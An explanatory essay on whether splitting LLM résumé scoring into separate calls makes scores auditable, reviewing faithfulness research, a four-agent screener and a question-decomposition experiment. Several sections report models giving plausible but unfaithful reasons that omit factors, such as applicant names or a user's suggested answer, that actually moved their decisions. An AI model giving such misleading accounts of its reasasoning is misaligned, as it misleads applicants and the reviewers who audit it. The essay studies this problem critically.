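# Does splitting résumé scoring into separate language-model calls make the reasons for a score easier to audit?

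## Résumé scoring by language model, and what counts as explaining a score

Résumé screening is the early stage of hiring in which an employer decides which applicants to consider further. Older screening software mostly matched keywords in a résumé against keywords in a job advertisement. Newer tools use large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in response to what they are given. Given a résumé and a job description, the model can return a score and a sentence or two of reasons. A recruiter who doubts the score, or an applicant who wants to contest it, will start with those reasons.

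Some designers split the job into several requests to the model: one to extract facts from the résumé, one to score them, and one to write the reasons. They say recruiters can then trace why a candidate got a score. That claim conflates whether the steps are recorded with whether the stated reasons produced the score.

### One call or several

A model call is a single request to a language model, with its own input and output. The simplest screener makes one call. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example from the freelance marketplace Malt. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a freelancer's profile and a client's project description, and told it to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 and justify the rating in at most two sentences. The model had to put the score on the first line and the justification on the second.

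The order of those lines matters because a language model produces its text piece by piece, each piece depending on what comes before it. Gemini had already written the score when it reached the justification, so the justification could not change the score. Hoffmann and colleagues mention that asking for an explanation improves performance on complex tasks, but the research they cite concerns chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of demographic bias in hiring, includes a prompt that asks for a rationale of two or three sentences before the verdict, so the rationale could influence the decision.

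A pipeline is a chain of model calls in which the output of one becomes input to the next. Here, an extraction step lists the facts in the résumé, a scoring step turns the facts into a number, and a justification step writes the reasons. Papers on the subject often call each step an agent, meaning one or a few model calls with a named role. Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built a screener from four such agents. They write in *AI Hiring with LLMs* that recruiters can "trace how a candidate was assessed and why a particular score was assigned".

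Résumé-screening designs differ in how they divide the work among calls. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares screening in one call with an exchange between a candidate-side agent and an employer-side agent, which took a median of eight calls per decision. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), the scoring call receives only a summary of the applicant and returns three whole numbers with no commentary, so any reasons a recruiter saw would have to come from another call. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes research moving toward a single interaction that covers both extraction and scoring. It also warns that opaque models restrict access to the information needed to interpret a result, whether they handle one stage or all of them.

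### Traceable, plausible, faithful

Traceability means that a reviewer can see what each step received and produced. A pipeline is traceable if it saves its intermediate texts. A single call leaves a record of only its input and output.

The other two terms come from research on explaining the decisions of language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. A faithful reason for a résumé score names the factors that produced it, while a plausible one sounds right to a reader whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be how the model reached it. They suggest that the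 worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

They also insist that nobody can establish faithfulness by reading explanations and judging their quality, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. So recruiters' approval of the reasons a tool gives is evidence only that those reasons are plausible. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a sensible rationale is evidence that a model can write rationales, which is useful, but not that it can identify where the decision came from. There is some reason to expect this gap to persist. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training on human text and human feedback favours explanations that resemble human reasoning but does not guarantee that they are faithful.

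A post-hoc rationale is a reason written to fit a score that something else has already set. The justification step of a three-call pipeline always writes post-hoc rationales, because its input includes the finished score. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar case, a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to put a model's decision into words, and say that it comes with "no faithfulness guarantee".

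A reason written after the score is not guaranteed to be correct, but it may be. A teacher who marks an essay on Monday and writes the comments on Tuesday may still report the grounds for the mark correctly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) say in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), by contrast, defines post-hoc reasoning as unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues' looser usage suits hiring pipelines better, because it leaves open whether a reason written after the score is correct, which is what one wants to find out.

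### An invented candidate

Suppose Amira Haddad applies for a job as a project manager, and the screening tool keeps this record.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Résumé | Amira Haddad; six years in logistics; led a team of three for eight months; project management certificate |
| Scoring | Extracted facts, job description | 6 out of 10 |
| Justification | Extracted facts, job description, score | "Limited leadership experience" |

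The record is complete, and the reason describes the candidate fairly, since eight months in charge of three people is not much. Now a reviewer changes only the name on the résumé, to Anna Hughes, and runs the pipeline again, which gives a score of 7.

Language models do not always give the same answer twice. Hoffmann and colleagues scored every pairing of profile and project three times with the randomness setting at zero, and 2.48% of pairings still varied, by at most one point. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, made twenty calls per résumé for this reason. Suppose, then, that the reviewer runs each version of the résumé twenty times, and it scores 6 every time under the name Haddad and 7 every time under Hughes. The name changes the score by one point, but the record, though complete, does not mention it as a reason, so the stated reason is not the whole reason.

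The stated reason may still be true. To test it, the reviewer has to change the leadership experience on the résumé. Suppose she restores the original name and adds two years of running a department of twenty. If the score rises from 6 to 8, leadership mattered as stated, and the reason was only incomplete. If the score stays at 6, the tool cited something that made no difference.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete when it omits a factor that influenced the answer and unsound when it cites a factor that did not. One explanation can be both. An incomplete explanation may conceal discrimination, while an unsound one may lead Haddad to spend two years acquiring leadership experience that will not change her score.

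A reason can also be wrong about the résumé, and a good record is the right tool for catching that kind of mistake. If the justification had been "no leadership experience", anyone could have refuted it from the extraction step's output, without running anything again. Such errors are not rare. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied models choosing among candidate answers to quiz questions, not among job applicants, and found that in about 32% of specific rejections the models cited a missing fact that was actually present.

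### Changing the input

The name swap is a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of the input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. A feature that shifts decisions without appearing in the stated reasons is an unverbalised factor. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) estimate how far a model's distribution of answers shifts when they change each concept in a question, such as a candidate's age or skills. They also count how often the model's explanations cite that concept as an influence. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two sets of numbers, so a concept with a large effect and no mentions lowers it. Gender had this effect when they asked the older model GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job.

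Counterfactual changes made on a large enough scale can show how a model weighs candidates without relying on the reasons it gives. Hoffmann and colleagues combined 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions, varying each attribute independently of the others. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, and a blank reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made almost no difference on average.

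Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes. Yet one model gave scores of 55 and 78 to two versions of an IT résumé that differed only in surname. Such pairs are decent evidence that an individual applicant's score can't be trusted just because the average shows no significant effect. They are poor evidence of a systematic bias, because Roy and colleagues picked them out after the fact and the gaps ran in both directions.

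When the stated reason for a score is something the candidate lacks, the natural test is to add it to the résumé. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate this with a model that has rejected a biology graduate for a software job. When asked for a minimal edit that would reverse the decision, the model changes the degree to computer science. They then submit the edited résumé in a fresh session, because the earlier conversation might influence the new decision. Their experiments used other tasks and models that are now old. The results varied so much by model, task and type of explanation that they advise against trusting such explanations in general.

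Rastogi's results suggest that a test of Haddad's leadership experience would also need a second, irrelevant edit for comparison, because editing a profile can change a decision whatever the edit contains. In one of his three experimental designs, adding the fact that the model had identified as missing changed its choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57), but the effect did not reappear with a second set of models. In another design, an irrelevant sentence had more effect when he attached it to the option the model had rejected by name than when he attached it to one the model had never mentioned.

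A gentler use of changed inputs asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models forecast a model's answer on a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. They score the improvement as a share of the improvement available:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

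Across 18 models, on tasks that included predicting whether an employee would soon leave, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. This is evidence that at least some stated reasons are informative. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every forecaster to the wrong answer. A model's own explanations also outperformed those written by a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A vendor who uses one model to score and another to justify the score may therefore get less useful explanations. The comparison does not show how well a fresh call to the same model would do.

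### Damaging the reasoning

The other family of tests changes the written reasoning and keeps the question the same. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. They also planted a mistake in one step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the written reasoning, it did not depend on that reasoning. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

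A reviewer can do the same to a hiring pipeline by deleting the line about leading a team from the extracted facts and scoring again. Damaging the justification would not be a useful test, because the score came before it and would remain a 6 even if she erased the justification.

Neither family looks inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs, instead of searching for perfectly faithful explanations.

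### What splitting could and could not deliver

If the scoring call receives only the extracted facts, the job description and its instructions, the rest of the résumé can affect the score only through those facts. Splitting the work this way leaves fewer places to look for the reasons behind a score, but it doesn't fully reveal them. The applicant's name may be among the facts, or may have affected how the extraction step worded them, and the scoring call is as opaque as a single call would have been. Luo and colleagues make the same point about breaking a problem into parts and answering each in a fresh context, where every part may still depend on something that the resulting explanation leaves out.

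So the claim that splitting makes scores easier to audit needs two kinds of evidence besides the existence of a record. The first is causal evidence that the factors cited in the intermediate texts moved the score, and that the texts don't leave out others that did. The second is evidence about what a person checking the score can learn from the record. A recruiter with Haddad's file open can confirm that she led three people for eight months, but can learn whether those eight months are why she lost points only by running the tool again on a different résumé.

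## A four-agent résumé screener that claims to be explainable

Lo and colleagues released their screener in April 2025 and presented it that June at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference. They built it because they objected to screening in a single call, arguing that recruiters find the result hard to interpret when one request extracts the facts, applies the criteria and justifies the decision. Their design copies a hiring department, with a language model filling each of four roles. The hiring assistant extracts the facts, the hiring manager scores the résumé, the hiring coordinator writes feedback and the data curator tidies up the numbers.

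### Four parts for a language model

The extractor takes a résumé in any layout and sorts its contents under six headings: the position applied for, self-evaluation, skills, work experience, basic information and education. Lo and colleagues also expect the model to infer missing details and recognise implicit skills. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the example of a language model that may credit an applicant with C++, a programming language, because she has worked on embedded systems, even if her résumé never mentions it.

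The evaluator scores the extracted details for a particular job. Before it does so, a program looks up relevant passages in company documents and adds them to the model's prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The program converts the job query and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares the two by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

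Here q is the vector for the query and d is the vector for a passage. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Every passage that scores 0.3 or higher goes into the prompt. The documents may include job requirements that HR staff upload, university rankings, lists of certifications, and patterns a language model has drawn from the résumés of outstanding past candidates.

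An employer can therefore change its standards by changing a document. Anyone can also paste new criteria into the prompt of a single-call screener, so Lo and colleagues are mistaken when they say it would need retraining or fine-tuning to change its standards.

The evaluator gives five scores. The right-hand column below shows the sample output that Lo and colleagues print.

| Category | Maximum | Sample |
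|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 1.0 |
| Skills and specialties | 2 | 1.5 |
| Work experience | 4 | 3.5 |
| Basic information | 1 | 0.8 |
| Education | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10 | 8.3 |

The maximum scores are the same for every job, but the standard within each category depends on the job. An applicant with little work experience should get more of the four points when applying to be an HR intern than an HR director.

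The summariser comes next and consists of three sub-agents. A chief executive agent looks at leadership potential, a chief technology officer agent at technical expertise, and an HR officer agent at soft skills and cultural fit. They start from the evaluator's scores, exchange arguments about the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and produce a paragraph of feedback. Finally, the score formatter turns the five scores into a plain list of numbers for other software to use.

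### A formula that does not fit the scores

Adding up the sample scores gives 8.3, but Lo and colleagues define the final score differently, as a weighted sum:

final score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ + w₅S₅

Each S is a category score and each w a fixed weight, and the weights sum to 1. The final score is therefore a weighted average, and since no category score can exceed 4, neither can the final score. With equal weights, the sample candidate would get 1.66. Yet Lo and colleagues report an average total of 7.76 for their system and 7.68 for the HR professionals who scored the same résumés, which makes sense only if the total is a plain sum out of 10.

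The formula and the table would agree if the evaluator marked every category out of 10 and the weights were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The weighted scores would then have the maxima in the table. But the paper doesn't give these weights, and it describes the evaluator as scoring directly on the smaller ranges. The mismatch is probably an error in the write-up, not the software. Even so, an auditor who applied the documented formula to the recorded scores would get a different number from the one on the recruiter's screen.

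### What Lo and colleagues claim

The paper's claims about explainability vary in strength. According to the introduction, dividing the work "enhances transparency and explainability", and recruiters can trace why a candidate got a particular score. According to the discussion, the modular design only "potentially enhances" both. The weakest claim, in a parenthesis in the introduction, is that recruiters can infer the evaluation criteria from the extracted résumé content and the generated feedback. A recruiter who has to infer the criteria from the feedback is guessing at the reasons for the score.

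The paper's strongest claim about explainability, made in its discussion section, is that the design allows "step-by-step tracking of how each extracted information contributes to the final assessment". None of the four agents produces such a record. The most detailed scores in the output are for five categories, and nothing connects a category score to a particular fact in the extracted résumé.

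Lo and colleagues compare their four-agent system with single-model screening in which recruiters receive only a final score. But a single call can return more than a score. Hoffmann and colleagues got a justification along with the score from one call, and a single call could just as easily return five category scores.

### Agreement with recruiters

The experiments test whether the system's scores resemble those of human recruiters. HR professionals scored 105 anonymised résumés on the five categories, mostly for HR jobs ranging from intern to director. Lo and colleagues then compared these scores with those from a single model call and from the full pipeline with retrieval. They ran both systems with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

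In the best result, from DeepSeek-V3, the pipeline's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the HR scores, compared with 0.70 for the single call. (Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.) The pipeline's average error was also lower, at 0.90 points compared with 1.08.

The 0.84 comes only from candidates whom the HR professionals placed in the top or bottom 10%, about 21 of the 105. Leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation, because strong and weak candidates are easy to tell apart. When Lo and colleagues widened the groups to the top and bottom 20%, the correlation was 0.70 for the pipeline and 0.67 for the single call. They don't report a correlation for all 105 candidates. For borderline candidates, they say only that discrepancies are to be expected and fall within a reasonable margin,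 though these are the candidates whose scores a recruiter most needs to be right. Dividing the work can also change the outcome for these candidates. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, the one-call procedure passed far fewer borderline applications than the exchange between two agents.

Lo and colleagues also treat the similar averages, 7.68 and 7.76, as a sign of high agreement. Two graders can have the same average while disagreeing about every candidate, and here their scores typically differed by 0.9 points.

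A bigger problem for the case for splitting is that the pipeline both divides the work and consults company documents, while the single call does neither. An evaluator given the employer's criteria might well agree better with HR professionals even without another call to prepare the résumé. The obvious comparison would have been a single call with the same documents in its prompt.

Lo and colleagues do not present such a comparison, but they ran a similar experiment in which they removed the extractor from the pipeline to measure the value of extraction. The summariser and formatter run after the evaluator has set the scores, so without the extractor, the scores come from essentially one call with retrieved documents. The table below lists those results between the other two. Spearman correlation, the second measure, compares only the order in which two graders rank the candidates.

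| Candidates included | Measure | DeepSeek-V3: single call | Retrieval, no extractor | Full pipeline | GPT-4o: single call | Retrieval, no extractor | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom 10% | Pearson | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Top and bottom 10% | Spearman | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Top and bottom 15% | Pearson | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
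| Top and bottom 15% | Spearman | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Top and bottom 20% | Pearson | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Top and bottom 20% | Spearman | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The version without the extractor accounted for 0.10 of the rise from 0.70 to 0.84. With GPT-4o, adding the extractor didn't improve the rank correlations. In the 20% groups, however, the version without an extractor had a lower Pearson correlation than the single call, and only the full pipeline had a higher one. These results give little reason to credit the division into steps, though they don't show that retrieval produced the whole improvement.

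In Lo and colleagues' own results, adding the extractor raised seven of the twelve correlations, left two unchanged and lowered three, although they write that extraction "consistently improves" both correlations at every threshold. The largest drop was from 0.79 to 0.74. Most of these changes are too small to mean much in so small a sample. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.84 from 21 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.93. Comparing results with and without the extractor on the same résumés is more precise than that interval suggests, but Lo and colleagues give no interval for any of the differences.

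They deserve credit for testing the extractor at all. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* found only a limited number of studies that treat parsing, the extraction of structured facts from a résumé, as a separate component.

Even a convincing gain in agreement with recruiters would be weak evidence about the reasons for a score. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that scores for a pipeline's final output hide failures inside it. For example, if the extractor dropped a certificate and the evaluator then gave too much credit for a degree, the total could still match the recruiter's. Zhao and Wei add that recruiters disagree with one another and that their judgments may reflect past inequities, so matching them does not prove that a score is correct.

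### Following a score back to the résumé

Suppose a recruiter wants to know why the sample candidate got 8.3. She can begin with the total, which is the sum of five recorded scores. The candidate lost half a point each on skills, work experience and education, and 0.2 on basic information. Full marks for education would have brought the total to 8.8. Because the five scores determine the total exactly, she can learn more from them than from the total alone. The only risk is that the formatter has copied a number wrongly, since it is a language model doing a job that a few lines of ordinary code could do. She can check for that against the evaluator's output.

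Going back one step, she finds that work experience earned 3.5 out of 4, and there the explanation stops. Lo and colleagues write the whole scoring step as a single equation:

S = LLM(R, J)

The scores are whatever the language model returns for résumé R and job J. The printed prompt consists of an instruction to score the extracted details for relevance to the job, followed by the retrieved criteria. It doesn't include a request for reasons, so the scoring call provides no explanation of the missing half point, not even an unreliable one.

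She does have the evaluator's input, which narrows down the possible reasons for a score but doesn't identify the actual ones. Suppose one of the retrieved passages was a university ranking. The record would show that the ranking was in the prompt and that education got 1.5 out of 2, but not whether the ranking affected the score. To find out, someone would have to remove the ranking and score the candidate again. She also can't assume that the five category scores are independent judgments, because they come from one call, and an impressive work history may have raised the score for skills.

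The retrieved documents are the best part of this record. If an employer's past hires mostly attended the same few universities, a summary of outstanding résumés may turn that into a hiring standard. In this design the standard is written down, so a reviewer can read it and strike it out before the evaluator scores anyone. But the benefit comes from writing the criteria down, so a single call with the same documents would offer it too.

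The link between the extracted facts and the résumé should be the easiest to check, because the recruiter can read the résumé. But Lo and colleagues write that recruiters can review each step "without requiring to examine the raw resume directly", and that the summariser removes the need for manual résumé review. A recruiter who follows this advice must rely on the extractor's output, where a skill that the model inferred looks the same as one that the applicant listed. If the model misses a certificate, every later step will treat the applicant as not having it, and the record will still look consistent to the recruiter.

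Amira Haddad's record could refute the reason "no leadership experience" only because the extraction was correct. If the extraction had left out the team she led, the record would have appeared to support that reason. Zhao and Wei recommend storing each extracted claim with a link to its source passage and marking it as supported, contradicted or unknown. A recruiter could then check a claim in seconds without reading the whole résumé, and an inferred C++ skill would stand out because it would have no source passage.

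The feedback, the part of the record that reads most like an explanation, is a post-hoc rationale because the sub-agents start from the finished scores. Its categories also differ from the evaluator's. The sub-agents discuss leadership potential, technical expertise, soft skills and cultural fit, while the evaluator scores self-evaluation, skills, work experience, basic information and education. Leadership and cultural fit have no separate scores, so a paragraph about weak leadership potential might describe something that lowered the candidate's work experience score or something that had no effect on her score.

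The paper's two samples of feedback advise the applicant on improving her résumé. One praises her grounding in HR administration and suggests adding figures, such as the number of people she has recruited. The other recommends deleting "nursing" and "driving" from her list of skills. Neither mentions a score or identifies anything that lowered one. Both ask for more consistent formatting, but that could hardly have affected the score, because the evaluator worked from details that the extractor had already put into a standard layout. A recruiter who took the feedback as the reasons for the score would probably be wrong about the formatting, at least.

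Lo and colleagues could have tested some of this with what they had, by deleting lines from the extracted facts and seeing which category score changed, but they didn't. The result would have been useful, because experiments outside hiring, on question answering, have found that separate calls can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. They also didn't give recruiters the record and ask them to explain or predict a score from it. HR professionals supplied scores for comparison, but Lo and colleagues don't report whether these professionals understood the system's scores.

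The data also rule out the name swap, because Lo and colleagues sensibly removed names and company names from all 105 résumés to protect privacy. But an employer would presumably give the system ordinary résumés, from which the extractor is supposed to collect company names. It also collects "basic information", which is worth a tenth of the total and never defined in the text.

### Other published pipelines

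Three other published pipelines, one earlier and two later, keep different records. None of their designers tested whether the stated reasons produced the result.

*Application of LLM Agents in Recruitment* (Gan, Zhang and Mori, 2024) describes a system that splits the work at a different point. A small model first sorts every sentence of a résumé into one of seven types, and the system deletes the sentences that contain personal information. A single call to GPT-3.5 then grades the remaining text out of 100 and summarises it in at most 100 words. Finally, a model in the role of chief executive receives only the grades and summaries of the top ten candidates, picks one and explains the choice.

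A reviewer can check the sorting sentence by sentence, which matters because it is imperfect. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels, was 87.73 out of 100 across the seven types. The grade comes with a summary but no stated reasons. The final choice does come with reasons. In one case, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose a candidate with a grade of 97. One explanation cites the grade as the highest on the list, while the other cites the candidate's experience and never mentions the grade, although both models were given it. Perhaps the model that cited experience would have made the same choice without the grade. Running it again without the grades would have helped test this.

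Gan and colleagues judged the model's reasons by reading them. When they asked for three database developers, they found its reasoning "well-articulated and convincing", and a manual review confirmed the choices. Yet the model described the third candidate as primarily a firmware developer, whose knowledge of device drivers offers "useful crossover skills", so the reasoning they found convincing supported someone who specializes in a different field.

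By December 2025 the idea had grown into something much larger. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, cite Lo and colleagues' screener among earlier work and complain that most résumé scorers rarely provide detailed justifications that a hiring manager can inspect or adjust. Their own system reads the résumé, a programming assignment and answers to screening questions, searches the applicant's public profiles, and combines three component scores:

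total = β × technical fit + (1 − β) × culture fit − risk penalty

All three components run from 0 to 1, and the employer sets β, the weight on technical fit. With β at 0.6, a technical fit of 0.8, a culture fit of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1 give a total of 0.66. Unlike Lo and colleagues' formula, this one is consistent with its components' ranges, so a reviewer can reproduce the total exactly.

The components still come from a language model, GPT-4o, which looks for things like vague phrasing, long gaps in employment and signs of AI-generated text. The report explains each component and any deduction, and Filatova and colleagues call it fully traceable. One deduction shows how hard full traceability is to achieve. Applicants who answer in writing instead of on video lose a little of their score, and about four in five never send a video. The formula has no term for this deduction, so it must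 be inside one of the components, and a rejected applicant would want to see it in the report.

Filatova and colleagues tested the system on 64 applicants for a job as a Python developer. It selected 16 of the 21 candidates an experienced recruiter would have interviewed and rejected 41 of the 43 the recruiter would have turned away. They estimate that it also cut the time needed to find one qualified candidate from 3.33 hours to 1.70. They conclude that it outperforms a professional recruiter, but it can only have done so on time and cost, because they used the recruiter's decisions as the standard of correctness. They did not test the explanations.

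*Agentic AI for Human Resources* (Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, 2026), presented in March at EACL, a language technology conference, describes the most recent of the three systems. It has the most detailed reports and the widest gap between the reasons it gives and the result. One call writes a rubric for the job, often with 12 to 20 criteria. Another rates the candidate low, medium or high on each criterion and justifies every rating with evidence from the résumé or interview. Yuksel and colleagues call this a transparent trail that hiring teams can audit, and it is a better record of ratings than anything in Lo and colleagues' design.

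The ranking, however, comes from other calls. The system has a model order small groups of candidates, typically five to ten per group, from strongest to weakest. A statistical method called the Plackett–Luce model then combines these orderings by giving each candidate a strength. A candidate's chance of coming first in a group is her share of the group's total strength, and the same rule applies to each later place among the candidates who remain. The prompt for the group comparisons forbids any justification, because explanations made the output long and less stable.

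Yuksel and colleagues say that the final report can show which criteria led to a candidate's position. But the comparisons return only an order, so any account of the criteria behind it would be a reconstruction. In their main experiment, the system also revised its rubric in each of 30 rounds, so a reviewer would need to know which version each comparison used.

Their evidence is again about agreement with human judgments. They report that 87% of the system's ratings fell within one level of a human expert's. On a three-level scale, only a "low" against a "high" counts as a miss, so a system that rated everyone "medium" would score 100%. The system's ranking scored at most 0.57 on a measure of agreement with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect. They call the output "transparent, auditable" in the abstract but acknowledge in the limitations section that some of the model's reasoning "remains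 opaque". If an employer interviews ten candidates and the one ranked eleventh asks why, she could receive a criterion-by-criterion report on her strengths and weaknesses from a call that had no part in ranking her.

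## An experiment on answering sub-questions in separate calls

The best controlled evidence that separate calls can make a model's reasons more faithful comes from general-knowledge quizzes. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave the same questions to the same model in one call and in several. Nearly all the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the model they tested shared its base with Claude 1.3. That model is long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the main reason separate calls helped would apply to any model.

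### Three ways to reason before answering

One of the questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With chain of thought, the model reasons in ordinary prose and then picks an answer, all within one call.

The second method also uses one call, but the model has to write its reasoning as a list of sub-questions and answers. For example, it writes "When did The Shins form?" and answers "1996", then writes "When did Paramore form?" and answers "2004", and concludes that the answer to the original question is yes.

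Factored decomposition also uses a list of sub-questions but spreads the work over several calls. The first call takes the question and writes the sub-questions. Each sub-question, such as when Paramore formed, then goes to a fresh call that doesn't include the original question. The model can use the answers to revise the remaining sub-questions, since one may depend on another. A last call receives the original question and all the sub-questions with their answers, and picks the final answer.

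The one-call list makes the experiment useful for judging hiring pipelines, because without it nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the separate calls or from the tidier format.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. Two of these, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, require the model to combine several facts. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers things people often get wrong.

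| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one call | Sub-questions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to truncated reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change, user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change, every example has answer A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Accuracy change, average of the two | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
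| Ordinary accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

### What the measures found

In Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, the model answers after its reasoning has been cut short. The score is roughly how often that answer differs from the one the model gives with its full reasoning, averaged over all the places to cut, so it would be 0 if the reasoning made no difference. Writing the reasoning as sub-questions hardly raised the score, but answering the sub-questions in separate calls nearly doubled it.

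The corruption test, also from Lanham and colleagues, plants a mistake in the reasoning. In this test, the sub-question format accounted for most of the gain, raising the share of changed answers from 9.6% to 28.7%, and separate calls added only another five points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that proportion held for factored decomposition, the model kept its answer despite about half of the errors that should have changed it.

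The biasing test adds something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a wrong answer and measures how far accuracy falls. In one version, the user names a wrong option as the probable answer and asks what the model thinks. In the other, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt is A. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no mention of either influence in the reasoning they read, so a fall in accuracy shows that the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

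The average of −3.6 makes factored decomposition look slightly better than it is, because it includes a 2.1-point gain that Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute to noise. The suggested answer is the more informative test. It lowered accuracy by 9.2 points with factored decomposition, much less than the 21.3 points with chain of thought, but that is still a substantial effect to leave out of the reasons.

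The one-call list did worse than chain of thought on both versions, so the list format cannot explain the gain on this measure. With a suggested answer, the one-call list lost 29.1 points, while the model lost only 16.6 when it answered from worked examples without writing any reasoning. A hidden suggestion swayed the one-call list more than any other method in this experiment, even though a recruiter would probably find a list of sub-questions easier to check than a paragraph of prose.

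Separate calls also lowered the model's accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and repeated it.

### A call cannot use what it never receives

Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected separate calls to help because a suggestion attached to the original question cannot affect a call that receives only a sub-question. The same argument applies to scoring a résumé.

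Suppose Amira Haddad applies for a second job, as a data analyst, and the screening tool asks how many years of experience she has with SQL, a language for querying databases. An ordinary program copies two job entries out of her résumé:

- Logistics analyst, 2019 to 2022: wrote SQL reports on late deliveries
- Logistics coordinator, 2022 to 2025: maintained the shipments database in SQL

A fresh call receives these entries and the question, and answers "six years". If a reviewer changes the name on the résumé to Anna Hughes, the program copies out the same two entries, and the call receives exactly the same text. Its answer may vary from one run to the next, but each possible answer is equally likely under either name. Writing T for the text that the call receives:

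P(answer | T, Haddad) = P(answer | T, Hughes) = P(answer | T)

This call doesn't need a name-swap test, and the equation holds however biased the model is. The equation doesn't show how the model got to six, and the model may have been wrong to count maintaining a database as SQL experience. But a recruiter who doubts the answer has only two lines to read.

Telling a model to ignore a name is much less reliable than withholding it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Compared with leaving out race and gender, mentioning them shifted the log-odds of a "yes" from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 up or down by an average of 3.85, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about 47. When they told the model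 to ignore race and gender, the average shift grew to 4.64.

They then put a redacted version of the scenario into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The answers no longer systematically favoured any group, but the average distance grew to 7.25. A redacted step inside the same call is therefore a poor substitute for a fresh call, where race and gender can't affect the answer because they aren't in the prompt.

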